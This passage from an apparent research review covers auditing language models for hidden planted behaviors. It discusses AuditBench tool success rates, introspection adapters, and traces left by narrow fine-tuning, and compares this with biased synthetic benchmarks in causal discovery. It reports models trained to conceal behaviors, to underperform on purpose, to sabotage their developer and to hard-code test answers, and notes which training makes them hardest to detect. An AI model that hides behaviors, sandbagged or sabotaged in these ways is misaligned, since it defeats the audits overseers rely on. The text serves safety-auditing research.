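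Agents that could search only the early training data often found the Oxford documents there almost immediately. The autoencoder gave these agents no further benefit.

### Thirteen sets of tools

The 2025 game had only one target model. AuditBench's 56 models cover every combination of its 14 behaviors, two planting methods and two kinds of concealment training. Some behaviors, such as flattery or growing steadily peppier, show up in most conversations. Others, such as praising the work of Anthropic researchers but not that of other users, appear only in particular situations.

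The auditor is an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It can always chat with the target and set its instructions. In 12 of the 13 configurations, it gets an additional tool. After producing 25,000 tokens, it makes ten guesses about the hidden behavior, and another model judges whether any is right. Sheshadri and colleagues ran the agent 16 times for each target and configuration.

Three of the black-box tools change how the target produces text:

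- Text completion gives it raw text to continue, without the usual chat format.
- User sampling makes it write the user's message.
- Prefilling forces its answer to begin with chosen words.

Each also has a scaffolded version, in which a helper model writes 20 or 100 varied prompts and runs them all at once. Another black-box tool provides conversations collected by Petri, an automated program that tests models for concerning behavior.

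Two white-box tools steer the target's activations, one toward honesty and one toward confession. The others are SAEs, activation oracles and the logit lens. Activation oracles are language models trained to answer questions about activations. The logit lens applies the model's final matrix to activations from an earlier layer, to show which tokens those activations make more likely.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
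|---|---|
| Scaffolded text completion | 58.0% |
| Scaffolded user sampling | 53.2% |
| Scaffolded prefilling | 51.6% |
| None | 35.5% |
| The same three tools without scaffolding | 34.5–35.0% |
| Petri conversations | 30.9% |
| Steering toward honesty | 22.3% |

Scaffolded text completion succeeded on 58.0% of runs overall, but its success rate differed greatly between planting methods. Against document-trained models, it succeeded on 86.6% of runs with SFT concealment and 82.6% with KTO. The overall average implies a rate of only about 31% against transcript-trained models. Sheshadri and colleagues note that text completion suits models trained on documents. A model trained on thousands of reports about its own behavior may reproduce one when asked to continue a text. Text completion would be much less useful for finding a behavior that had developed without anyone writing about it.

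The effect of white-box tools also depended on the target's training. With SFT concealment, they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on document-trained models but made almost no difference on transcript-trained ones. With KTO instead of SFT, they lowered the success rate by 3.5 percentage points on document-trained models and 3.8 on transcript-trained ones.

These changes nearly cancel out, so the five white-box tools were on average about as good as no tool. Much of this is because steering toward honesty lowered the average. The published averages imply that the other four tools were on average about 3 points better than chat alone. Activation oracles and steering toward confession did best, while SAEs and the logit lens helped little on any type of target.

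The researchers tuned the white-box tools' settings, such as steering strength, on 12 of the models with SFT concealment and none with KTO. This could explain part of the drop on KTO models, but not why the tools failed to help on transcript-trained models with SFT concealment, because six of those were among the 12.

The average success rate across all tools was 51.3% on the easiest type of target (documents and SFT) and 22.2% on the hardest (transcripts and KTO). On the hardest type, nine of the 12 tools did worse than chat alone, and none improved on it by more than 2.1 points. All 56 targets have the same base model and the same 14 behaviors, so the ranking of tools depends heavily on how the researchers planted and hid a behavior. Sheshadri and colleagues say nobody knows which type best approximates a future frontier model, and recommend testing on many types.

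There are only 14 models of each type, so a single behavior can noticeably affect these averages. For example, on document-trained models with SFT concealment, the agent found a bias against AI regulation in one of 16 runs with chat alone and in eight with SAEs. That improvement alone adds about 3 points to the SAE average for this type of model. Activation oracles and scaffolded text completion did even better on this behavior, with 14 and 15 successes.

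### Why useful evidence doesn't always help the agent

To develop their tools quickly, Sheshadri and colleagues also tested them without the agent. They checked whether a language model could name the behavior from a tool's outputs, or whether single outputs contained strong evidence of it. Tools that did well in these tests did not always help the agent, a mismatch the researchers call the tool-to-agent gap.

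In two thirds of the runs that offered unscaffolded text completion, the agent never used it. With this version, the agent succeeded only about 15% of the time on the document-planted behaviors that scaffolded text completion reliably reveals. Both versions give access to the same information, but the scaffolded one doesn't rely on the agent to think of good prompts.

A tool can also distract the agent from methods that work. Models steered toward honesty often reported faults they didn't have, and the agent spent its time investigating those faults. Petri helped the agent identify some behaviors but made it worse at identifying others: the agent found excessive deference to users in 41 of 64 runs with Petri, up from 17 without it, but found a hidden concern for animal welfare in only 37, down from 60.

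An agent may see relevant evidence and still not form the right hypothesis. One target model cheats on impossible programming problems by hard-coding the answers to the test cases. SAEs showed features about the input and output formats of competitive programming, a clue to this behavior. But the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code, and never tested for that kind of cheating.

The gap means that an audit measures a tool and an auditor together. SAEs could score low because they miss the relevant information or because Claude Haiku 4.5 can't make good use of what they provide. The same tools might therefore rank differently with a more capable agent. Repeating AuditBench with agents of different ability would show how stable the ranking is.

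### Newer tools and other planted behaviors

*Introspection Adapters* (Shenoy, Yang et al., April 2026) reported a new best result on AuditBench. An introspection adapter is a small set of extra weights that makes a model describe its own unusual behavior. The researchers train one adapter across hundreds of models with known planted behaviors, then attach it to a new model built on the same base model.

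With the adapter, the agent succeeded in 59% of runs, compared with 53% for the next-best tool and 44% for the best white-box tool. The adapter's lead over black-box tools is uncertain, because Sheshadri and colleagues report 58.0% for scaffolded text completion on the corrected models. Shenoy and colleagues may have used the models from before the correction. Rerunning the adapter and the older tools on the same corrected models would show which is better.

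They also tried an adapter on the copy of the 2025 game's target that Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues built for *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (2025). Across 100 questions, the model's answers disclosed 16 of the 52 biases, compared with two without the adapter, but never mentioned its underlying objective. On the original target, natural language autoencoders helped agents find the objective but didn't significantly increase the number of biases they found. The better tool therefore depends on whether the auditor wants to list the behaviors or find their cause.

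Adapters often report behaviors that a model doesn't have. Shenoy and colleagues tested two models trained to underperform deliberately, which ten earlier detection methods had failed to identify reliably. With the adapter, 33.0% of responses from these models reported some kind of deliberate underperformance, but so did 15.8% of responses from AuditBench models that had no such behavior.

Adapters also work less well on behaviors that the base model already had when adapter training began. For two AuditBench behaviors, the rate of correct reports fell from 22–26% to 8–10%. This matters for frontier models because developers may not have an earlier version known to be free of the behavior.

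In *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026) found that introspection adapters missed some of seven planted behaviors entirely and consistently reported wrong ones instead. Their own adapter, which also uses the audited model's training dataset, detected all seven and made about half as many false reports. According to *WaXup* (2026), one likely weakness of the original method is that an adapter quickly memorizes the models it trains on. Adding blends of those models to the training set improved the adapter's reports on the Qwen3 14B versions of the AuditBench targets.

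Whether a tool helps can also depend on the type of behavior. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, planted three medical biases in Llama 3.1 8B and audited 163 of the resulting models. SAEs, steering toward honesty and a relative of the logit lens all helped auditors find a bias toward choosing lower drug doses for Asian patients. But on a bias toward aggressive treatment of young patients, steering lowered the auditor's score by 0.21 on a scale from 1 to 5.

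Auditors recovered the racial bias best overall and the age bias worst. In AuditBench, too, white-box tools helped most on the easiest targets to audit. This is discouraging because auditors most need these tools when ordinary questioning fails.

Anthropic has also planted behaviors to test the audit it runs before releasing a model. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage the company but didn't train them to conceal it. A person working with an auditing agent identified all three and didn't flag either of the two harmless models. An audit that catches only 37% of such saboteurs would find all three about 5% of the time, so the test can't rule out a high miss rate. The AuditBench results suggest that saboteurs trained to hide their behavior would be harder to find.

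## Do planted behaviors look like those learned in ordinary training?

Audited models with tens of billions of parameters are much closer in size to frontier models than Tracr or InterpBench networks are, but the way they acquired their behaviors is less realistic than their size. Researchers usually plant a behavior through narrow fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on thousands of texts about one subject. A frontier model that became biased or deceptive in ordinary training would have learned this alongside everything else. If narrow fine-tuning leaves traces that ordinary training doesn't, a method could do well in an audit just by detecting them.

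### Reading the training topic from unrelated text

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, found such marks with a simple subtraction. They ran a model and its fine-tuned version on the same 10,000 ordinary texts. At each of the first five tokens, they took the activations from the middle layer and averaged the difference:

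$$\bar{\delta}_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\left(h^{\text{ft}}_j(x_n) - h^{\text{base}}_j(x_n)\right)$$

Here $x_n$ is a text, $j$ is the token position, and "ft" marks the fine-tuned model. Both models read the same text, so most of what the text contributes cancels out. Averaging then removes differences that vary from one text to the next, leaving what fine-tuning adds to the activations regardless of the text.

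The researchers interpreted this vector with the logit lens and with Patchscope, which inserts the vector into a prompt about repeating words and records which words the model predicts. They also steered the model with the vector. In a version of Gemma 3 1B trained on false facts about baking cakes, Patchscope's top word was "Culinary". When the researchers steered this model and asked it for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it wrote about a cake baking method.

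They tested 33 model organisms built from seven models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Twenty had learned false facts, six had learned to give harmful advice, and six gave hints about a secret word. One had acquired a preference for cats through training on sequences of numbers. An agent based on GPT-5 then tried to identify the subject of each organism's training.

| Agent's evidence | Prompts it could send | Broad objective found | Detailed description |
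|---|---|---|---|
| Activation differences | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| Activation differences | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Ordinary outputs only | 50 | 39% | 1% |

The agent given the activation differences did better with no prompts than the black-box agent did with 50. This is useful for auditing narrowly fine-tuned models, but it may not carry over to models trained in other ways. The same analysis found few or no traces of broad chat training, and weaker traces in models adapted to a wider domain.

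The effects of narrow training can stand out even against those of broader training. In one test, Minder and colleagues compared fine-tuned chat models with the versions from before chat training, so the difference included both chat training and the narrow fine-tuning. The agent still identified the planted facts about as well as it had earlier.

Chat training covers many subjects, so there is no single topic for traces to reveal. We therefore can't infer from the absence of traces after chat training whether a specific bias learned during it would leave a trace.

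### Why the traces appear

Minder and colleagues suspect overfitting. If every training document is about cakes, a model can improve its predictions by making baking words more likely all the time, and the training data contains no other text on which this would make its predictions worse.

To test the idea, they replaced the part of the fine-tuned activation that lies along $\bar{\delta}$ with the original model's value. All three models became worse at predicting the fine-tuning documents. The Qwen and Llama models became better at predicting ordinary text, as overfitting would imply. Gemma became slightly worse at this, but replacing unrelated directions had a similar effect in that model.

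This explanation suggests mixing in unrelated text as a remedy. The researchers kept the number of documents about a false fact at 40,000 and varied how much web text they added. One web text for every ten documents already weakened the traces considerably. With equal amounts, the agents no longer reliably identified even the broad topic.

However, mixing also weakened the models' belief in the false facts, especially in Llama 3.2 1B, so some of the drop in readability could come from this weaker belief. Mixing seems to have worked better in *Narrow finetuning is different* (Cloud and Slocum, 2025). Slocum's first models mentioned implanted facts in conversations only loosely related to them. After he mixed in generic data, new models still believed the fact but seemed less preoccupied with it.

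### One behavior, seven training methods

To separate a behavior's readability from its strength, researchers need organisms that show the behavior equally often. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) built 61 such organisms from OLMo 2 1B and Gemma 3 1B. They planted three harmless behaviors: belief in eight false facts about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, and a habit of mentioning submarines in military contexts.

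The researchers trained some organisms on example conversations, some on synthetic documents, and some with direct preference optimization (DPO), which teaches a model to favor one of two answers. They used each method with and without an equal amount of unrelated data, which makes six versions. For the seventh, they reran the DPO stage of OLMo's original training with the behavior worked into part of the data. The model then learned the behavior alongside everything else that stage teaches, which is closer to how an unwanted behavior might arise in practice.

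The researchers adjusted the learning rate and the amount of data until the versions showed a behavior about equally often on relevant prompts. Nearly all had rates within six percentage points of the integrated version's. The researchers also checked that the behaviors rarely appeared on other prompts. They left out the submarine models trained on documents because some revealed the behavior in ordinary outputs.

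They then applied four white-box techniques: activation oracles, steering with activation differences, the logit lens, and the Jacobian lens, a variant of the logit lens that corrects for how representations change between layers. For most combinations of behavior and technique, scores differed widely between the easiest and hardest versions. On average, activation oracles pointed to the right behavior 41.1% of the time for trained organisms, but only 10.8% of the time for those with integrated training. The integrated versions also had the lowest or second-lowest steering scores in nearly every case, but the logit lens revealed the preference for Italian food fairly well in the integrated version.

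Apart from the low scores for integrated training, the training methods had no stable ranking. A method that made one behavior easy to read could make another hard to read, and the ranking also changed with the technique and the base model. The source of the data mattered too. Submarine organisms trained on synthetic data were generally harder to read than those trained on data adapted from existing collections, although both groups mentioned submarines equally often.

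Chance in training probably doesn't explain these differences. When Szablewski and colleagues retrained the cake models with the data in two other orders, the scores barely changed. But most techniques did poorly on the cake facts, so the scores had less room to vary than they would have for a more readable behavior.

Mixing in unrelated data had no consistent effect either. In eight comparisons with activation oracles on OLMo, it substantially lowered the score twice, raised it twice and made little difference four times. This may still be compatible with the earlier finding that mixing removes the traces, because Minder and colleagues used other techniques (the logit lens, Patchscope and steering) and let the strength of the belief vary. In the matched organisms, the logit lens tended to score lower after mixing, though many of its readings were too close to noise to compare, and there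 was too little steering data to judge. A builder can't assume that mixing makes an organism harder to read with every technique.

### Harder to read is not the same as more realistic

Szablewski and colleagues found a way to produce hard-to-interpret organisms with fewer resources. They used each trained organism (the "teacher") to generate conversations, then trained a clean model from the other family (the "student") on those conversations. The students showed the behavior about as often as their teachers did.

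| Organisms | Behavior identified with activation oracles |
|---|---|
| All trained organisms | 41.1% |
| Integrated DPO | 10.8% |
| Students of conversation-trained teachers | 28.9% |
| Students of document-trained teachers | 21.7% |
| Students of teachers given DPO after their original training | 6.0% |
| Students of integrated DPO teachers | 4.8% |

The researchers suggest that fine-tuning data often have an unnatural style, which students don't inherit because they are trained only on a teacher's ordinary answers. If so, the style of the data matters as well as how narrow they are. The students learned their behavior by imitating conversations after their original training, yet they were much harder to read than most other organisms trained that way.

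That makes students useful as difficult test cases but not realistic ones, because a frontier model is unlikely to acquire a harmful behavior in the same way. Integrated training has a better claim to realism because it resembles what developers do, but it covers only one stage of training. Szablewski and colleagues expect behaviors learned earlier, such as in pretraining, to be even harder to detect, but nobody has yet tested this in this setup.

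Their strongest results also depended on having the original model for comparison, which auditors of frontier models may not have. For the Italian food organisms, activation oracle scores varied widely across training methods when the oracles were given activation differences, but were roughly equal when they were given only the organism's activations.

### Checking more than the planted behavior

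Narrow fine-tuning can also damage abilities that have nothing to do with the planted behavior. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang and colleagues propose comparing each organism with its original model on several points:

- It should show the behavior when the trigger is present, and not when it is absent.
- It should keep its general knowledge and the quality of its chat answers.
- Its written reasoning should be hard to tell apart from the original model's.
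- Its activation differences on unrelated text should not reveal the training topic.

For written reasoning, a language model sees a passage and judges which of the two models wrote it. If its accuracy is $d$, the organism's score is

$$\min\big(2(1-d),\,1\big)$$

Guessing gives an accuracy of 50% and a perfect score of 1. An accuracy of 75% gives 0.5.

The researchers applied these checks to 80 of the Pando models that answer yes or no by a hidden rule. The released models averaged only 0.467 on natural reasoning, meaning the judge could tell them from the original about 77% of the time. Retraining them with DPO improved this score, their knowledge and their chat quality. The logit lens tended to become more helpful for recovering the rule in the models whose knowledge and chat quality improved most.

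A similar pattern appeared in 19 organisms from *The Model Organism Lottery*. The better an organism's general knowledge, the better the logit lens revealed its planted behavior, with a correlation of +0.76. An unrealistic organism can therefore make a method look worse than it is, whereas the traces of narrow fine-tuning make methods look better than they are. Because these biases run in opposite directions, we can't correct for the lack of realism by lowering every score.

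The audits of the 163 models with medical biases gave less consistent results. The largest correlation, +0.79, was between how often a model mentioned its bias in its written reasoning and how well an auditor without white-box tools identified the bias. This makes sense because the auditor can read the reasoning. But mentioning the bias is not one of the proposed criteria, so the correlation doesn't show that realistic organisms are easier to audit. Differences between the three biases could also account for much of the correlation, since the models mentioned the racial bias in 79% of the relevant cases, the gender bias in 44% and the age bias in 9%.

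The correlations with the criteria themselves were weaker and differed in sign. Among models with the racial bias, those with better medical accuracy had more bias-related words in their Jacobian lens readings (+0.49). Among models with the gender bias, those with better chat quality had fewer (−0.40). We can use these criteria to identify a damaged organism, but not to predict whether the damage will raise or lower a method's score. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't shown any of these relationships to be causal.

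### Conflicting advice on building organisms

Minder and colleagues recommend mixing in as much unrelated data as possible without losing the planted behavior. Wang and colleagues advise against mixing in chat data without a specific reason. Chat data made the organisms' written reasoning less natural in all six of their comparisons. Organisms trained on one list-heavy set of chat data used bullet points in 11.1% of their reasoning, compared with 1.5% for the original model.

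The two recommendations address different problems. Minder and colleagues mixed web text into training documents that left strong traces in the activations. The medical organisms learned from multiple-choice questions and had almost no such traces, so there was little for mixing to remove. A builder could check for traces first and mix in other data only if they appear.

Another option is to undo part of the fine-tuning by averaging the weights of the original and the fine-tuned model:

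$$W = (1-q)\,W_{\text{original}} + q\,W_{\text{fine-tuned}}$$

In one organism with the age bias, setting $q = 0.8$ left the behavior about as frequent as before. Moving toward the original weights brought medical accuracy and reasoning closer to the original model's. Merged models had the best combined scores for all three biases, but only 58 of 315 showed their bias reliably enough to pass, compared with 34 of 72 unmerged DPO models. The merged models' pass rate was lower partly because the researchers also tried low values of $q$.

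Both the checks and the merging rely on the original model as the standard of realism, but that model doesn't have the behavior. A model that learned the same behavior in ordinary training would be a better comparison, and it might also differ from the original in its reasoning and abilities. Researchers don't have such a model for any of these biases.

### Is there one behavior to find?

An audit assumes that the planted behavior is stable enough to describe. Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026), in *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, tested this by asking models 175 clear questions 20 times each. A language model sorted the answers into positions that no single speaker could sincerely hold together. They measured the spread as entropy:

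$$H = -\sum_k p_k \log p_k$$

Here $p_k$ is the share of answers in position $k$, and $e^H$ is the effective number of positions. For a given model, $e^H$ is 1 if its answers are always in the same position and 2 if they are split equally between two.

Models from OpenAI and Anthropic averaged about 1.06. Narrow fine-tuning of GPT-4.1 raised $H$ by 0.10 to 0.85, and the largest increase multiplies the effective number of positions by about 2.3. A model trained to write insecure code gave five incompatible descriptions of itself when asked who it was. Another model, whose training data matched Hitler's biography, often named Hitler when asked who it was, but was just as likely to do so when a user asked "Who am I?" It seems to have learned a tendency to bring up Hitler more than a persona.

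For models like these, an auditor who reports a single hidden goal or persona may be describing something that isn't there. The two least coherent model types had also lost 16 and 20 points on a math test, so some of their contradictions may come from general damage. Arcadia Alignment's *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried* (2026) also raises concerns about damage, including a loss of instruction-following in many released organisms.

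The incoherence may be avoidable. When Graham and colleagues mixed innocuous data into the training of models with a political slant on economics, coherence returned to normal. They ran only a few trials, and these models were less incoherent than the worst cases to begin with.

### How deeply do models believe implanted facts?

Implanted facts provide the most encouraging evidence that planted behaviors can resemble those learned in ordinary training. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tested whether models use such facts in related tasks, defend them under pressure, and represent them the way they represent true statements. They implanted 24 false facts in Llama 3.3 70B, one at a time, and compared three methods: instructions in the prompt, direct edits to the weights, and training on 40,000 synthetic documents mixed with 40,000 web texts.

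One fact was that cakes should bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. A model that believes this should use the higher temperature when writing code for a smart oven, and allow for more wear when estimating a bakery's maintenance costs. Models trained on documents often made these connections. They usually kept the belief even when the researchers told them that their training had included something false, and when another model argued against it over four turns. Prompted models also used the facts in related tasks but often gave them up when challenged, and edited models did poorly on most tests.

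The results depended on how plausible the fact was. A model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law in physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to criticize a text that stated it.

For a stricter test of the internal representations, Slocum and colleagues implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in Llama 3.1 8B. They trained probes to separate true from false statements on all topics but one, then tested them on the remaining topic. The probes detected most of the false facts, but missed all those about events after the model's knowledge cutoff and three of the five about events shortly before it. The researchers caution that the model doesn't necessarily disbelieve the facts the probes detected. The probes may have responded to quirks of the synthetic documents, which used more words expressing surprise than ordinary web text.

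Despite these results, planted facts could still leave readable traces in a model's activations. The probes test whether the model represents a statement as true, while activation differences show whether the statement's topic is active when the text is about something else. A model could represent a false fact exactly like a true one and still activate its topic far too much in unrelated text. The tests also covered only isolated facts, and a hidden goal or a tendency to deceive may be learned differently.

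### The case for better-built organisms

Large model organisms have realistic size and general abilities, but the evidence gives good reason to doubt that their behaviors are stored as they would be after ordinary training. It is less certain how much this matters for frontier models, because the experiment that most directly compares integrated with narrow training used models of about one billion parameters and harmless behaviors. The studies of larger models don't include a comparison with an equally strong version of the same behavior learned in broader training.

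Another defense of model organisms is that real training is sometimes narrow. Cloud and Slocum note that customers can fine-tune OpenAI's models on narrow data and deploy them, and that the later training of frontier models is probably much narrower than pretraining. Some dangerous behaviors might also resemble planted ones. A model that schemes against its developers might represent scheming even in unrelated conversations, and a method that detects topics active out of context would then be useful.

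Cloud and Slocum also argue that researchers can extrapolate from narrow fine-tuning if they understand the phenomenon well enough. Their example is subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a preference from seemingly unrelated data, as the cat-loving organism did. A theory predicts when this should happen under other kinds of training too, so the fine-tuned models aren't the only evidence for transfer.

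Minder and colleagues remain optimistic about organisms built under harder and more realistic conditions. Szablewski and colleagues recommend testing every interpretability method on organisms made in many ways, including integrated training and distillation, and matching the organisms on how often they show the behavior. A method that works on all of them is less likely to depend on how one organism was trained. Integrated training takes far more compute and requires the original training data, which outside researchers rarely have for frontier models. Developers have that data, and could train a harmless behavior into a large model during full post-training, plant the same behavior in a copy by narrow fine-tuning, and compare how well each interpretability method finds it in the two models.

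## What happened when other sciences relied on synthetic benchmarks?

Narrow fine-tuning can leave traces that let an interpretability method do well for the wrong reason. In 2021, some causal discovery researchers noticed a similar problem in their own field, where the simulated data used to score methods contained an easy clue to the right answer. Biologists who infer gene networks have compared methods on both simulated and real data, so their results show more directly how well rankings transfer from one to the other.

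### Recovering causes from simulated data

Causal discovery tries to work out from data which variables cause which others. The answer is a graph with an arrow from each cause to its effect. Researchers know the true graph for very few real datasets, so they usually test their methods on simulated ones. They draw a random graph, give each arrow a random weight and each variable a random amount of noise, and calculate every variable from its causes:

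$$X_j = \sum_i w_{ij} X_i + N_j$$

Here $w_{ij}$ is the weight of the arrow from $X_i$ to $X_j$, and $N_j$ is the noise. They then run a method on the data and compare its graph with the true one, for example by counting the arrows they would have to add, remove or reverse.

Suppose X causes Y and Y causes Z, both weights are 1, and each noise term has variance 1. Then X has variance 1, Y = X + noise has variance 2, and Z = Y + noise has variance 3. Sorting the variables by variance recovers the causal order without any causal reasoning. Rescaling each variable to variance 1 makes this impossible. In real data, sorting by variance can give the wrong order, because variance depends on the unit of measurement. Recording X in centimeters instead of meters would multiply its variance by 10,000 and put X last.

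Reisach, Seiler and Weichwald (2021), in *Beware of the Simulated DAG!*, showed that standard simulations contain this clue. They defined varsortability as the share of directed paths whose last variable has a higher variance than the first. A value of 1 means that sorting by variance gives the causal order, and 0.5 means that variance carries no information about it. Varsortability averaged above 0.94 in the graphs they simulated with common settings. One reason is that researchers often drew weights with sizes between 0.5 and 2. Two thirds of these exceed 1 and so amplify the variation that passes along the arrow.

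To show how much this matters, they built a deliberately simple baseline called sortnregress. It sorts the variables by variance, then uses sparse regression to predict each variable from those before it. On the raw simulated data, sortnregress matched NOTEARS and GOLEM, two methods with strong published results. After every variable was rescaled to variance 1, NOTEARS and one version of GOLEM did far worse.

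### Why NOTEARS depends on units

NOTEARS, which Zheng and colleagues introduced in 2018, looks for a matrix of weights $W$ that minimizes the squared error $\|X - XW\|^2$ without allowing loops in the causal graph. A variable with no arrow pointing to it contributes its whole variance to the error, so the method tends to draw arrows from low-variance variables to high-variance ones.

The first two variables of the example are enough to show this. The table gives the total error for each direction of the arrow.

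| Data | X → Y | Y → X | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 + 1 = 2 | 2 + 0.5 = 2.5 | X → Y |
| Both rescaled to variance 1 | 1 + 0.5 = 1.5 | 1 + 0.5 = 1.5 | Neither |
| X multiplied by 100 | 10,000 + 1 = 10,001 | 2 + 5,000 = 5,002 | Y → X |

*Unsuitability of NOTEARS for Causal Graph Discovery* (Kaiser and Sipos, 2021) independently found the same weakness. In a simulation with four variables, NOTEARS came close to the true graph on the original data but reversed an arrow after standardization. LiNGAM, a method that relies on the noise not following a bell curve, found the right graph both times. When Kaiser and Sipos multiplied one variable by larger and larger factors, it gradually changed from a cause to an effect in the graph NOTEARS produced.

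Kaiser and Sipos (2021) concluded that NOTEARS is unsuitable for finding true causes in real data. They also noted that its creators had not claimed its graphs were causal, although many later papers treated them as causal.

### Standardizing the data is not enough

Many researchers responded by standardizing their simulated data. But standardizing doesn't change correlations. In the three-variable example, the correlation still rises from 0.71 between X and Y to 0.82 between Y and Z, because noise makes up half of Y's variance but only a third of Z's.

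Reisach, Seiler and Weichwald tested a rule for inferring the direction of a chain from rising correlations. The table shows how often this rule and variance sorting were right, compared with 50% for random guessing.

| Chain | Variance sorting, raw data | Variance sorting, standardized | Rising correlations, standardized |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 variables, weights 0.5 to 2 | 97.5% | 50.1% | 73.0% |
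| 10 variables, weights 0.5 to 2 | 99.4% | 50.0% | 97.0% |
| 10 variables, weights 0.1 to 0.9 | 62.6% | 51.2% | 56.1% |

Standardization removes the first clue completely, but with the usual weights, the second still gives away nearly every long chain. Smaller weights make both clues much weaker.

*A Scale-Invariant Sorting Criterion to Find a Causal Order* (Reisach, Tami et al., 2023) extended this to whole graphs. Ideally, the method would sort the variables by the share of each one's variance that its causes explain, which is 0 for X, 1/2 for Y and 2/3 for Z. Calculating this share requires knowing the causes, so the method uses $R^2$ instead, the share of a variable's variance that all the other variables together can predict. $R^2$ is 0.50 for X, 0.75 for Y and 0.67 for Z. Sorting by $R^2$ puts X first but swaps Y and Z, so two of the three directed paths are in the right order and the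 "R²-sortability" is 2/3.

In larger simulated graphs, $R^2$-sortability is often much higher. When it was close to 1, a baseline that sorts by $R^2$ beat one established method, PC, and did as well as or better than another, FGES. The researchers had standardized these data and used Gaussian noise, so the data alone couldn't determine the graph without further assumptions. The baseline succeeded because it relied on an assumption that the simulation's usual settings made true.

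Standardizing can also make the data less realistic. If the example chain continued to a tenth variable, noise would make up only a tenth of that variable's variance. Once rescaled, variables far down a chain become almost exact copies of the ones before them.

Both papers tested the methods on a real protein-signaling dataset with 11 variables and a consensus graph of 17 arrows. In the 2021 analysis, varsortability was only 0.57, and no method dominated. In the 2023 analysis, R²-sortability was 0.82 in the full dataset, and the researchers counted how many effects of interventions would be inferred incorrectly from each graph. PC averaged 43.7 errors and the $R^2$ baseline 48.1, compared with 52.6 for a random order and 53 for a graph with no arrows. One small dataset can't show what is typical, and the researchers say that how common high R²-sortability is in real data remains an open question.

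### The defense of synthetic experiments

The critics did not give up simulation. Reisach and colleagues recommend generating data with different levels of R²-sortability and always reporting how well the simple baseline does. In their 2021 paper, they also argue that methods should use variance if it carries causal information in a real dataset.

*Position* (Poinsot, Panayiotou and colleagues, 2025) argues that synthetic experiments are necessary for assessing precisely what causal machine learning methods can do, and that the fault is in how researchers currently run them. It proposes principles for running them more rigorously. The history of varsortability supports the case for synthetic experiments, because researchers could diagnose that problem only by knowing the true graphs and changing the scale of the data while keeping everything else the same.

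Chevalley, Roohani and colleagues (2022) are more skeptical in *CausalBench*. They accept simulation as a first check, but argue that simulated data tend to match the assumptions of the method under test and leave out complications that nobody has thought of. They still used a simulated dataset to check that new scores behaved sensibly before applying them to real data.

### Gene networks in simulations and in cells

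Some genes produce proteins that raise or lower the activity of other genes. A gene regulatory network has an arrow from each of these regulators to its targets, and biologists try to infer the network from measurements of each gene's activity. Since the 2000s, the DREAM challenges have tested methods for doing this in open competitions.

One of these competitions, DREAM3, produced a close parallel to varsortability. On the first of five simulated networks with 100 genes each, the winning method had an area under the precision-recall curve (AUPR) of 0.69, where 1 is perfect, and the runner-up had 0.21. According to *ENNET*, later analysis suggests that the winning method relied heavily on the simulator's measurement noise following a bell curve. DREAM4 no longer used this noise, and the same method came seventh.

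The 2010 DREAM5 competition included one simulated network and the real networks of *E. coli* and yeast. *TIGRESS*, written by a participating team, reports that participants learned which data were simulated only after submitting their answers. The table shows AUPRs from *Fast and accurate inference of gene regulatory networks*, which compares methods including some developed after the competition.

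| Method | Simulated | *E. coli* | Yeast |
|---|---|---|---|
| ENNET | 0.438 | 0.054 | 0.019 |
| PORTIA | 0.383 | 0.110 | 0.028 |
| TIGRESS | 0.307 | 0.067 | 0.020 |
| GENIE3 (winner in 2010) | 0.288 | 0.096 | 0.021 |
| PLSNET | 0.238 | 0.043 | 0.020 |
| ARACNe-AP | 0.174 | 0.056 | 0.020 |

The absolute scores don't transfer. The drop in AUPR may exaggerate this, because the AUPR of random guesses depends on the fraction of possible arrows that are real. AUROC doesn't have this problem, since random guessing always gives 0.5, but it falls too. GENIE3's AUROC is 0.81 on the simulated network, 0.62 on *E. coli* and 0.52 on yeast.

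The ranking transfers only partly. Across the six methods, the rank correlation between the simulated network and *E. coli* is 0.26, or 0.80 without ENNET, which falls from first to fifth. Exact patching had a similarly large influence on the correlations in MIB. But ENNET isn't the only gene-network method that drops on *E. coli*. *KBoost* reports that its own method scores 0.43 on the simulated network and 0.04 on *E. coli*.

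More recent benchmarks use single-cell measurements. BEELINE (Pratapa and colleagues, 2020) combines synthetic networks with seven real datasets of 383 to 1,071 cells each. Chevalley and colleagues summarize BEELINE as finding that most methods perform quite poorly on single-cell data.

CausalBench is much larger and uses real interventions, with over 200,000 measurements of human cells in which researchers had turned down a single gene. Interventions should make causes easier to identify, and in simulations they do. *Comparison of interventional causal structure learning algorithms for gene regulatory network inference* (Sprengel and Velten, 2026) simulated networks of 10 genes and scored five methods on a combination of precision and recall, where 1 is perfect. The four methods that use interventions scored between 0.76 and 0.92, while GRNBoost2, which doesn't, scored 0.53.

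On CausalBench's real data, this advantage disappeared. GRNBoost, an earlier version of the same approach, tied for first place on one cell line and came second on the other. GIES, which uses interventions, did no better than GES, a version of the algorithm that doesn't. On the first cell line, 52% of the links GIES predicted appeared in biological databases, compared with 59% for GES and 26% for random links.

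Some of this reversal may come from the scoring. GRNBoost ranked highly mainly because it finds most of the links, though it also reports many false ones, while Sprengel and Velten's score gives more weight to precision. The databases used as answer keys for the real data are also unreliable. A link missing from them may still exist, and the precision of GES on the first cell line ranged from 0% to 59% depending on the database. But Sprengel and Velten also found unreliable performance on a different set of real data, which they attribute to noise and to methods that work poorly with many genes.

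Sortnregress came first on one of CausalBench's cell lines and third on the other, so the order of variances seems to carry some information about real gene networks. The variables are all gene activities measured in the same way, which makes their variances easier to compare than those of variables with unrelated units. In the simulations, the link between variance and causal order was an artifact that the designers introduced unintentionally, but a similar link can also occur in nature.

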